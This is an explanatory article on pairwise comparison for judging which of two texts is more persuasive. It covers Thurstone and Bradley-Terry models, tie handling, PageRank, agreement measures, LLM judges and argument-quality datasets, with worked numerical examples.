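# Pairwise comparison for judging which of two texts is more persuasive, and how well LLM judges do it

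## What it means to judge persuasiveness by comparison

In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two things and says which has more of some quality. In persuasion research, the judge reads two arguments, advertisements or appeals and picks the more persuasive one. The main alternative is absolute rating, also called pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one text at a time on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. The judge can be a person or, as has often been the case since about 2023, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to written instructions. The statistical theory of pairwise comparison dates from the 1920s. Examination researchers later applied it to essays, and chatbot researchers use it to rank competing systems.

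### One pair, two ways of asking

Suppose the question is whether a city should make its buses free, and two short texts both argue that it should.

> **Text A.** Free buses are faster. When nobody has to pay the driver, the bus pulls away sooner and everyone on the route gets home earlier.

> **Text B.** A cleaner who starts work at five in the morning has no other way to get there. For her the fare is a tax on having a job, and the city could abolish it tomorrow.

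Maria scores texts A and B out of 10 and gives each a 7. When asked which is more persuasive, she picks B. Tom, a harsher judge, gives A a 4 and B a 5, and he also picks B.

Two people can score each text two or three points apart and still both choose B. A researcher who saw only their choices would not know that their scores differed, whether B is a good argument or the better of two poor ones, or how far ahead B is. The size of the lead appears only over many choices. If 95 judges in 100 pick B, the gap is wide, and if 53 do, it is narrow. Statistical models turn such proportions into scores.

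### Why researchers distrust ratings

The most common complaint about scoring texts with numbers is that judges use the scale differently. Maria and Tom each have their own idea of what a 7 means, so an average of their scores reflects their scoring habits as well as the quality of the texts.

Coarse scales also produce ties. Suppose a judge scores 100 texts in whole numbers out of 10 and, like many judges, rarely goes outside 5 to 8. If she spreads the texts evenly over those four scores, 1,200 of the 4,950 possible pairs are tied, about one in four. Averaging over several judges breaks the ties but adds the assumption that the steps of the scale are equal. A text with scores of 9 and 5 has the same average as a text with two 7s, which is fair only if the step from 7 to 9 is worth as much as the step from 5 to 7. For judges who save the 9 for exceptional texts, the step from 7 to 9 is worth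 more.

People often score the same item differently when they rate it again. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, from −4 to 4. They showed 180 of the terms to the same workers twice, minutes or days apart. In 37% of cases the second score differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and the inconsistency grew with the time between ratings.

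They then compared ratings with a close relative of pairwise comparison, in which a worker sees four terms and picks the most and the least positive. Those two picks determine the order within five of the six possible pairs. To measure reliability, they randomly split the judgments into two halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the scores. With all the data, the correlation was 0.98 for the comparative method and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases built on a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the comparative method reached 0.79 and ratings 0.17. Whole arguments are even harder to judge, but the experiment did not include any.

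Ratings can show where an item falls on a fixed scale, which comparisons alone cannot. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared the paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between judges' rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons alone gave a ranking in arbitrary units, so the researchers used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to set where a 2 or a 4 lay.

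### From Thurstone to essay marking

The theory goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone. An observer who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the things are on the observer's mental scale. If the observer picks one handwriting specimen over another 55 times in 100, the two are close together, and if the observer picks it 99 times, they are far apart. The observer never has to assign a number to either. Thurstone first required the researcher to specify what the observer is to compare. He meant the method for matters of taste and opinion as well as for weights and shades of grey, and his examples include English compositions and opinions on disputed public issues.

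Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe how examiners moved from judging scripts against an internal standard to comparing one script directly with another. In a trial, Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, gave fifteen experienced markers pairs of English essays by secondary school students, allowed no ties, and told them they could go with their gut reaction. A choice took about 3.7 minutes, compared with about 8.9 minutes to mark one essay in the usual way.

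Pairwise comparison needs so many choices to be reliable that it saves no time overall. With four comparisons per essay, reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays) was only 0.38. It reached 0.87 at about nineteen comparisons per essay, and at that rate judging 1,000 essays would take 568 hours, against 149 hours for ordinary marking by one person.

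It is doubtful that people judge better when they see two texts side by side. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 essays that 17 examiners had each marked in the ordinary way and that other examiners had compared in pairs. They turned the marks into artificial comparisons by treating the essay an examiner had marked higher as that examiner's choice and settling ties at random. Scores built from these comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as scores built from the real ones. This suggests that the gain comes from collecting many judgments per text and combining them with a model that removes differences in severity, which could also be done with ratings. The case for pairwise comparison is then mostly practical, because the question is simple and a judge's harshness doesn't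 lower a text's score.

### The settings of a comparison

The question "Which is more persuasive?" leaves a lot unspecified, so two studies that both report pairwise judgments of persuasiveness may have measured quite different things.

Researchers have to choose which texts to pair. Texts A and B share a topic and a side, so a judge's view of free buses favours neither. If researchers pair A with a text that opposes free buses, a judge may pick the one she already agrees with. If they pair it with a plea for school uniforms, she has to compare arguments on different subjects, and her interest in buses or schools may decide the result. Pairs on the same topic and side best isolate the effect of the writing. Pairs on opposite sides are closer to a debate, which is useful if that is what the researcher wants to study.

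Comparison methods also differ in the answers they allow. Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments, and neither did Walland and Benton. A forced choice picks up slight preferences, but judges who have no preference must guess. Zhao and colleagues let their experts declare a tie, which avoids the guessing, but judges may differ in how readily they do so, which is a smaller version of the problem with ratings. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) had an LLM compare two texts on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for no difference. This records the strength of a preference but again raises the question of whether the steps are equal.

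The wording of the question probably matters most. A judge could be answering any of these:

- Which text is more convincing to you?
- Which would be more convincing to most people?
- Which contains more persuasive language?

Maria might answer B to the first question because she once had such a job, A to the second because everybody likes a faster bus, and B to the third because of "a tax on having a job". When the wording doesn't specify an audience, judges supply their own. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), a study of 155 students and 100 members of the public, found that most people had more than one person or group in mind when they judged a message, and that the choice varied with the message and the judge. The more people or groups they considered, the higher they rated the message. The study also distinguished judgments of a message's overall impact from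 judgments of its particular attributes, which is roughly how the first two questions differ from the third.

Prompts for LLM judges also vary in how closely they define the quality being judged. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) uses a readability prompt that casts the model as a school teacher and asks only which text is easier for students to understand. Its essay-quality prompt lists criteria, including a well-supported point of view and accurate use of evidence. A researcher who writes such a list for persuasiveness gets more uniform judgments, but they reflect how well each text fits the researcher's theory of persuasion.

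The choice of task may matter more than the scoring method. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen LLMs. The tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another. The tests of manipulation did not agree with those or with one another, partly because the more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks. The paper presents this as tentative.

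### The LLM judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate texts in place of a human rater. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name. Its models are now several generations old, but its judging formats are still in use.

In pairwise comparison, the model receives a user's question and two answers. The prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells it to act as an impartial judge, to ignore the order and length of the answers, to write a short explanation, and then to output a verdict for the first answer, the second, or a tie. In single-answer grading it receives one answer and, after a short explanation, gives a score from 1 to 10. This is absolute rating with a machine as the rater. (They also describe a variant that adds a reference solution, which suits mathematics and has no obvious counterpart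 for persuasion.)

They describe a trade-off similar to the one for human judges. Grading texts one at a time scales easily, because 100 texts need 100 judgments, whereas comparing every pair needs 4,950. But it can miss small differences, and absolute scores are likely to shift more than choices between two texts when the judge model changes. To guard against a model that favours whichever answer comes first, they ran each pair twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

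"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested LLM judges on answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions, and compared their judgments with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties aside, OpenAI's GPT-4 made the same choice as a human 85% of the time when it compared two answers directly, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. GPT-4 also reached 85% when it scored each answer separately, though it produced more ties. The people and the models were judging which chatbot answer was more helpful, so these figures don't show that an LLM can tell which of two arguments will persuade people.

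### Perceived persuasiveness and actual persuasion

When a person or a model answers a pairwise question, they report perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive the judge says a text is. Actual persuasion is the measured change in belief, attitude or behaviour that a text causes in its readers. To measure that for Text B, a researcher would ask people their view of free buses before and after they read it, or randomly assign some people to read it and others to read something unrelated, and then compare the groups. The participants don't need to have an opinion about the text itself. Perceived and actual persuasiveness can easily differ. Maria may already favour free buses, and so choose B without changing her view, while a dull paragraph of figures might lose every comparison and still change the views of a few sceptics. Experiments are needed to find out how often the winner of a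 comparison also changes more minds, because agreement among judges doesn't measure this.

### Measuring agreement

Two judges who choose at random between two texts will agree half the time, so raw agreement starts from 50%, not from zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two judges:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

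In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on generating text with LLMs, human annotators agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. If they chose each answer equally often, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.5 and kappa is (0.56 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.12, about an eighth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both annotators instead picked the first text 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the same 56% would give a kappa slightly below zero.

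Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from the pooled answers of all the judges. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.44 / 0.50, again 0.12. Alpha is the more flexible of the two measures because it works with any number of judges and with missing data, which is normal when each judge sees only some of the pairs. On a graded scale, it can also count a disagreement between −3 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1.

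Agreement on ratings can't be compared directly with agreement on choices, because the chance of two people matching by luck is different for a score out of 10 and a pick between two texts. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) converted each rater's scores into the choices they implied, left out pairs with equal scores, and reported both raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for matches by luck. The choices people made directly still agreed more than the choices implied by their scores.

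Correcting for chance can also change how two results compare. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, their human judges agreed 63% of the time, only seven points above the 56% for persuasive arguments. But with three possible answers, chance agreement is about 33%, so 63% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, nearly four times the kappa for persuasiveness.

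## From choices to scores

Suppose 30 people compare Text A with Text B, and 20 pick A. To score each text, a researcher has to turn that proportion, and the proportions for all the other pairs, into positions on one scale. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on their two strengths.

### The Bradley-Terry model

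Write πᵢ for the strength of text i, which is always a positive number. The model is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A text with strength 2 beats a text with strength 1 two times in three. A text with strength 20 beats one with strength 10 equally often, because the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two strengths.

Most software works with the logarithm of the strength, λᵢ = ln πᵢ, which turns the formula into the logistic function:

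P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λᵢ − λⱼ))

In this form the gap between two texts is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Gaps add up, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that this rule about odds is enough to derive the whole model. They also recount that Ernst Zermelo published the model in the 1920s in work on chess, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

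To estimate the strengths, the researcher looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, summed over all pairs:

ℓ = Σ [ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j) + wⱼᵢ ln P(j beats i) ]

At the maximum, the number of wins the model predicts for each text equals the number it actually got.

A third text on free buses, Text C, argues that the city would save the cost of its ticket machines. Thirty judges compare each pair.

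| Pair | Wins for the first text | Wins for the second text |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 10 |
| B and C | 20 | 10 |
| A and C | 24 | 6 |

A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16. A simple way to find the strengths is to start with a strength of 1 for every text and then repeatedly replace each one with

πᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [ nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) ]

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times judges compared i with j. After one round A's strength is 2.75 times C's, after two rounds it is 3.5 times, and it settles at 4. The final strengths are 4, 2 and 1. They fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) is 20 out of 30, 2/(2 + 1) is 20 out of 30, and 4/(4 + 1) is 24 out of 30. Real data never fit this well.

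The method fails if a text, or a group of texts, never loses to any of the others. If A had won all 60 of its comparisons, its estimated strength would be infinite, because every increase in strength would make the results a little more probable. Researchers usually solve this by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths.

### Elo points

Many rankings report strengths in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The conversion, as Kargi and Salinas (2026) give it in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, is:

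Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × λ ≈ 1500 + 174 × λ

The 1500 is a convention. If the average log-strength is set to zero, A gets 1620 points, B gets 1500 and C gets 1380. Judges pick the higher-scoring text two times in three when it leads by about 120 points, four times in five when it leads by 240, and ten times in eleven when it leads by 400.

### Thurstone's version

Thurstone's model of 1927 starts from the judge's impressions. A text strikes a judge as a little more or less persuasive each time she reads it, and these impressions vary around an average μ according to the normal distribution, the bell curve. She picks whichever text makes the stronger impression at that moment. If all the impressions vary independently and by the same amount, which can serve as the unit of the scale, then:

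P(i beats j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √2 )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 appears because the difference between two impressions varies more than either does alone. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both models as one formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between two texts' scores. The models differ only in the curve that turns this gap into a probability, which is normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley and Terry.

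In the example, the two models' predictions are almost impossible to tell apart. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 80.6% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 80%, a difference of less than one vote in 30 judgments. The gap is wider for very unequal texts. If two texts are four steps apart, with each step a two-in-three win rate, Thurstone's model predicts 95.8% and the Bradley-Terry model 94.1%.

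Hamilton and colleagues distinguish the two models by how a judge forms an impression of a text. Thurstone's model follows if the impression is the average of many small reactions, and the Bradley-Terry model follows if it is the strongest single reaction. It is hard to say which is closer to how people read an argument, but the fitted scores are usually very similar, so most researchers choose the Bradley-Terry model because it is easier to compute.

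### Preferences that go in a circle

Both models rule out some patterns of choice. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Judges would break this rule if they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 20 votes to 10.

Each text has 30 wins and 30 losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair. All three get 1500 Elo points, the score we would expect if the judges had chosen at random. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the estimated strengths depend only on each text's total wins. Reversing every preference in the circle would therefore give the same scores.

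A circle can appear even when every judge is consistent. Suppose ten of the 30 judges rank the texts A, B, C from best to worst, ten rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 20 votes to 10. A researcher who reported three equal scores would miss that each text is the favourite of a third of the judges. Cattelan mentions that a circle can also arise when items have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. A judge might compare A and B on emotion but B and C on cost.

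To find such patterns, the researcher has to compare the model's predictions with the results for each pair. In this example, a chi-square test, which compares predicted and observed counts, gives a value of 10 with one degree of freedom. If the model were true and the votes independent, a value at least that large would occur about 0.2% of the time. Cattelan describes a version of the model that gives each text two strengths instead of one. This version can represent circles but no longer produces a single ranking.

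### Ties

When judges may answer "equal", the researcher has to decide how to count ties. If 16 of 30 judges pick A, 6 pick B and 8 answer "equal", A's lead depends heavily on how the researcher counts those 8 answers.

| Treatment of the 8 ties | A's lead over B, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 170 |
| Half a win for each text | 120 |
| A full win for each text | 94 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 132 |
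| Davidson model | 170 |

The most common way to handle a tie is to give each text half a win. Kargi and Salinas enter each tie as two opposite results, each with a weight of one half, which is equivalent. Entering both results at full weight would count each tie as two judgments. With 8 ties among 30 judgments, the total would rise to 38, the texts' scores would move closer together, and the result would look more certain than it is.

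The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models instead add a parameter, ν, for how readily judges declare a tie. In the Rao-Kupper model a judge does so whenever the difference between two texts falls below a threshold, and the chance of a win becomes

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ)

with ν at least 1. In the Davidson model the chance of a tie is

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Under this formula, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the two strengths, so with a single pair, leaving out the ties doesn't change the lead. With more than two texts, ties affect the scores because in both models texts of similar strength tie more often.

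The choice of method often changes the gaps between scores more than their order. Cattelan gives the example of a survey in which 303 Vienna students compared six European universities. With ties split in half, the model estimated a 66% chance that a student would prefer London to Paris. With a tie threshold, it estimated 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Both methods ranked the universities in the same order, but Cattelan warns that the results can differ more when ties are frequent.

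A single tie parameter may also be too simple. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The errors for ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair reduced them about a hundredfold. Arguments could well behave the same way, since two bland texts may tie more often than two vivid ones that are equally strong.

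Some ties mean that the judge was inconsistent, not that it found the two answers equal. Like Zheng and colleagues, Kargi and Salinas swap the order of each pair and record a tie if the LLM judge's preferred answer changes. The scoring model can't distinguish these ties from real judgments of equality.

### PageRank

Some researchers have scored arguments with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search ranking. To apply it, they draw an arrow from the loser to the winner for every choice. Imagine a reader who starts at a random text and keeps moving to a text that beat the current one, picking it in proportion to how many of the current text's defeats it inflicted. A text's score is the share of time the reader spends there. (Google's version also has the reader jump to a random page now and then.)

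In the example with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the reader spends 38% of the time at A, 36% at B and 26% at C. The order is right, but A's lead over B has almost disappeared, although A beat B two times in three. PageRank raises a text's score for its wins but doesn't lower it enough for its defeats, and B lost 30 times while A lost only 16. Hamilton and colleagues show that dividing each score by the number of defeats corrects this. The shares are in the ratio 16 to 15 to 11 and the defeats are 16, 30 and 44, so the corrected scores are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which are in the same 4 to 2 to 1 ratio as the strengths.

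The uncorrected scores can put the worst item first. Hamilton and colleagues take three teams with these same win rates and let the weakest play six times as many matches against each of the other two. Its win rates and the Bradley-Terry strengths don't change, but PageRank now ranks the weakest team first because it has more wins. PageRank is therefore risky when some texts appear in more comparisons than others.

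UKPConvArgRank, a dataset much used in research on arguments, contains PageRank scores. Crowdworkers chose between pairs of arguments from online debates, and the most probable answer was estimated for each pair. PageRank was then run on each topic to produce the reference ranking, as Simpson and Gurevych (2018) describe in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*.

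### Gaussian process preference learning

The methods so far can't score a text that nobody has compared. Simpson and Gurevych used one that can, called Gaussian process preference learning. It keeps Thurstone's formula for the choice between two texts but makes the strength of a text a function f of its measurable features, x:

P(i beats j) = Φ( (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) / √2 )

The features were about 32,000 linguistic measurements, such as word counts, punctuation and sentiment, and 300 numbers that represent the meaning of the words. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here it treats texts with similar features as likely to have similar strengths. The choices update that distribution, giving each text an estimated strength and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A text with no comparisons still gets a score, based on the texts it resembles, but with more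 uncertainty.

Simpson and Gurevych trained their Gaussian process method on 31 of 32 sets of arguments, each on one side of one topic, and tested it on the remaining set, repeating this for each set. With the best settings, it predicted the more convincing argument in 80% of pairs, compared with 79% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, using the same features. The difference was larger for rankings. The rank correlation with the reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.67 for the Gaussian process and 0.48 for the support vector machine. But the reference ranking came from PageRank, so a high correlation shows agreement with an imperfect standard. The 80% also comes from pairs with confident labels, after ties and contradictory answers were removed. When trained on single, uncleaned votes, the Gaussian process fell to 77% and the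 support vector machine to 70%.

They also compared the Gaussian process with PageRank on small artificial cases. In one, three arguments beat each other in a circle, and a fourth beat a fifth. Both methods scored the three in the circle equally, but the Gaussian process put the fourth above the fifth, while PageRank placed both below the circle. In another case, they added nine undecided votes. PageRank could not use them, but the Gaussian process moved the scores closer together.

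The method's weakness is that its scores are partly guesses from surface features. When Simpson and Gurevych used only the linguistic measurements, the model gave too low a score to arguments that made a logical point but contained spelling or grammar errors.

### How many comparisons

With n texts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which comes to 231 for 22 texts and 499,500 for 1,000. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't need comparisons of every pair, because it can estimate the gap between texts A and C from comparisons of each with B. It does need a chain of comparisons linking every text to every other.

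If a researcher picks pairs at random, the number of comparisons needed for a usable ranking of n texts grows roughly as n ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 22 texts this gives about 68 comparisons, instead of the 231 needed to compare every pair, and for 1,000 texts about 6,900 instead of nearly half a million.

These figures are closer to a minimum than a target. With 68 comparisons, each of the 22 texts appears about six times. In Walland and Benton's essay-marking trial, scores were unreliable at four comparisons per essay and reliable at about nineteen. Nineteen comparisons for each of 22 texts would take 209 judgments, nearly as many as judging every pair once. Skipping pairs therefore saves few judgments when the set is small, but many when there are hundreds of texts.

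### Confidence intervals and repeated votes

Even 30 judgments per pair leave a lot of uncertainty. In the example, A leads B by 120 Elo points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 230. That interval already includes the indirect evidence from comparisons with C. With only the 30 direct judgments, it would run from about −10 to 250, and the researcher couldn't rule out that B is the better text. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many judgments.

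These intervals are right only if the votes are independent, and votes often aren't. Suppose the 30 votes on A and B came from six judges who each voted five times. A judge who likes B for personal reasons will probably pick it again, so her later votes add little information. If the correlation between votes by the same judge is 0.5, a standard correction for grouped data divides the number of votes by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 30 votes then give about as much information as 10 independent ones. If the same were true of every pair, the true interval for A's lead would be about 1.7 times as wide, running from about −70 to 310. A researcher who ignored the repetition would report a clear lead where there isn't one. An LLM judge that answers the same question many times has this problem more severely, because its answers may hardly vary.

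Votes by the same judge on different pairs can also be dependent. If Maria prefers emotional texts, her preference affects every comparison she makes that includes one. Cattelan reviews models that allow for this by letting each text's strength vary between judges around an average. These models are more realistic but much harder to compute.

Collecting many votes on one pair is also a problem, even if they come from different people, because the two texts may interact in a way that has little to do with their general strength. For example, B may answer the exact point that A makes. Three hundred votes on that pair will measure its result precisely, but they are less useful for estimating how B compares with other texts than 30 votes on each of ten pairs that include B.

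A practical remedy is to resample whole judges. In an ordinary bootstrap, researchers repeatedly draw individual votes at random from the data and refit the model each time to see how much the scores vary. Drawing judges instead, with all of their votes, gives intervals that reflect how much the result depends on who took part. Researchers can also resample whole pairs this way.

No resampling method can detect an error that all the votes share. Kargi and Salinas had eight LLM judges compare answers from 55 chatbots and converted their choices into Elo points. These scores differed from ratings based on human votes by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. The LLM judges tended to rate weak chatbots too low and strong ones too high, and this error repeats in every resample. To make 90% intervals that allowed for it, the researchers had to base the widths on errors observed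 for other chatbots, and the typical interval spanned 132 to 261 points.

### What the scores leave out

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 100 points to every text's score changes no prediction, so the 1500 in the middle of the scale doesn't stand for an average or neutral text. Like a single choice, the scores don't show whether the texts are good or bad, and the top-ranked text may persuade nobody. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers while one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

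One way to add a reference point is to include a text that makes no argument. Its score would show which texts judges find more persuasive than no argument, but not whether those texts change anyone's mind.

For the same reason, scores from separate topics are not comparable. If one group of judges ranks texts on free buses and another ranks texts on school uniforms, each ranking is centred on 1500. A bus text with 1620 points and a uniform text with 1560 have each done well against other texts on the same topic, but we can't tell from these scores which is more persuasive. To put both sets on one scale, the researcher needs linking comparisons, either some direct choices between bus texts and uniform texts or at least one text that appears in both sets. Direct choices across topics bring back the risk that a judge chooses based on the topic rather than the argument.

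The size of the gaps also depends on the judges. Suppose the 30 people who compared A and B had chosen at random half the time. A's expected share of the votes would fall from 67% to 58%, and its lead would shrink from 120 Elo points to about 58, although neither text had changed. A 100-point gap therefore doesn't mean the same thing with attentive judges as with careless ones, and an LLM judge may produce a larger gap than people do simply because it is more consistent.

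## How far people agree on which text is more persuasive

People agree on which of two texts is more persuasive more often than they would by chance, but sometimes only slightly. Chance-corrected agreement reaches 0.61 in a dataset of texts and their rewrites, but is only about 0.12 in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where two people made the same choice 56% of the time. Much of the difference comes from which texts researchers pair, what they ask about them, and which answers they discard.

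### The main datasets

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took arguments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites. They sorted the arguments into 32 sets, each containing arguments for one side of one question, and paired every argument in a set with every other. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each of the 16,927 pairs. Workers could pick either argument or call the two equally convincing, and they had to write a short reason. They were instructed to be objective and not to judge whether the position itself was true.

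In one pair, both arguments were for requiring physical education in schools. The first relied on a claim that 112,000 people had died from lack of exercise, and the second on a claim that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers picked the first because it used a statistic, mentioned health or was less harsh. The fifth called the pair a tie because neither argument cited evidence.

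Habernal and Gurevych did not report kappa or alpha because other researchers had disputed whether such measures suit crowdsourced data. They used a statistical model called MACE, which estimates how reliable each worker is and which answer to each pair is most probable. In their pilot study, the best-ranked worker on each pair gave that answer 93.5% of the time. This figure greatly overstates how often two people would agree, because the worker's own vote helped to determine the answer and the model had already ranked that worker as the most reliable. Even if five judges chose between two texts by tossing coins, each would side with the majority 69% of the time.

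To clean the data, the researchers first dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain answers, which left 16,081. They then removed the pairs whose most probable answer was a tie, about one in five of those left. Finally, they removed 1,142 pairs that would have created a circle of preferences, which left 11,650 pairs, 69% of the original number. Circles appeared sooner when the researchers kept the ties, so they concluded that people judge "more convincing" more consistently than "equally convincing". Simpson and Gurevych tested their scoring method on the 11,650 pairs.

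*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM Research, 2019) collected arguments of 8 to 36 words from debate club members and people who attended their events. For each pair of arguments, 15 to 17 crowdworkers chose the one they thought most people would prefer to use for that side of the topic. After quality control, the average kappa between workers over about 14,000 pairs was 0.42. The majority choices rarely formed a circle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Of 892 groups of three arguments in which workers had judged every pair, 96.2% contained no circle, compared with the 75% expected from random choices.

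In a follow-up from the same group, *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) reported an average kappa of 0.12 for judgments of single arguments, not pairs. Ten people read each of 30,497 arguments on its own and said whether they would recommend it to a friend who was preparing a speech. The researchers calculated scores from these yes-or-no answers and used direct comparisons only to check the scores. Seven people judged each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs on which fewer than 70% agreed.

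Agreement between workers cannot be calculated for the Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset, because no two workers compared the same pair of arguments on the same quality. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) collected the dataset's 41,859 judgments on 1,271 arguments from debate websites. There are about 14,000 judgments for each of three qualities: rhetorical (persuasive effect and style), logical (structure) and dialectical (contribution to the discussion).

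The 0.61 comes from Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They had LLMs rewrite short texts from news, clickbait, online debates, charity appeals and US presidential debates to sound either more or less persuasive. Three people then compared each of 2,697 originals with its rewrite, saying which used more persuasive language and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. The annotators could not answer "equal".

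In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2, a model now several generations old, write arguments about climate change. They told it to use a different strategy each time, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust or giving emotional support. Ten people chose the more convincing argument in each pair. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

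| Dataset | What judges chose | Pairs | Judges per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | The more convincing argument, or a tie | 16,927 | 5 | Not reported |
| Toledo and colleagues | The argument most people would prefer | About 14,000 | 15–17 | Kappa 0.42 |
| Gienapp and colleagues | The better argument on each of three qualities | About 14,000 | 1 | Cannot be calculated |
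| Pauli and colleagues | The text with more persuasive language, and by how much | 2,697 | 3 | Alpha 0.61 |
| Breum and colleagues | The more convincing argument | About 200 | 10 | Kappa 0.52 |

### Why the figures differ so much

Text B is about a cleaner whose bus fare is "a tax on having a job". If an LLM rewrites it as "Some early workers may rely on the bus, and free fares could be of some help to them", almost everyone will say that the original uses more persuasive language. Comparing Text B with Text A, which argues that free buses are faster, is much harder. Both are competent arguments with different strengths, and people who care about speed may disagree with people who care about fairness. This second comparison tests whether judges have the same taste in arguments, rather than whether they notice a deliberate difference, as the first does.

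The design of Pauli and colleagues' dataset makes the difference even easier to notice. Their instructions to the LLMs suggested emotional appeals, loaded language, name-calling, exaggeration and inclusive language, and their guide for the judges listed the same techniques as signs of persuasive language. The judges were therefore looking for the features that the LLMs had been told to add or remove. This is a good way to measure persuasive style, but it makes a high alpha unsurprising.

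Agreement also fell when the rewrites were less obviously different. When the LLMs weakened a text, the judges' majority choice matched the intended direction substantially or almost perfectly for every model and source. When the LLMs strengthened a text, the match was usually worse. For posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it was no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon made these posts difficult for the models and the judges. Another possible reason is that the posts' writers were already trying hard to persuade, so the models had less to add.

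The same effect appears outside persuasion. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, people agreed 95% of the time on which of two captions fitted its image better. The paper attributes this partly to the large gaps in quality between many of the items.

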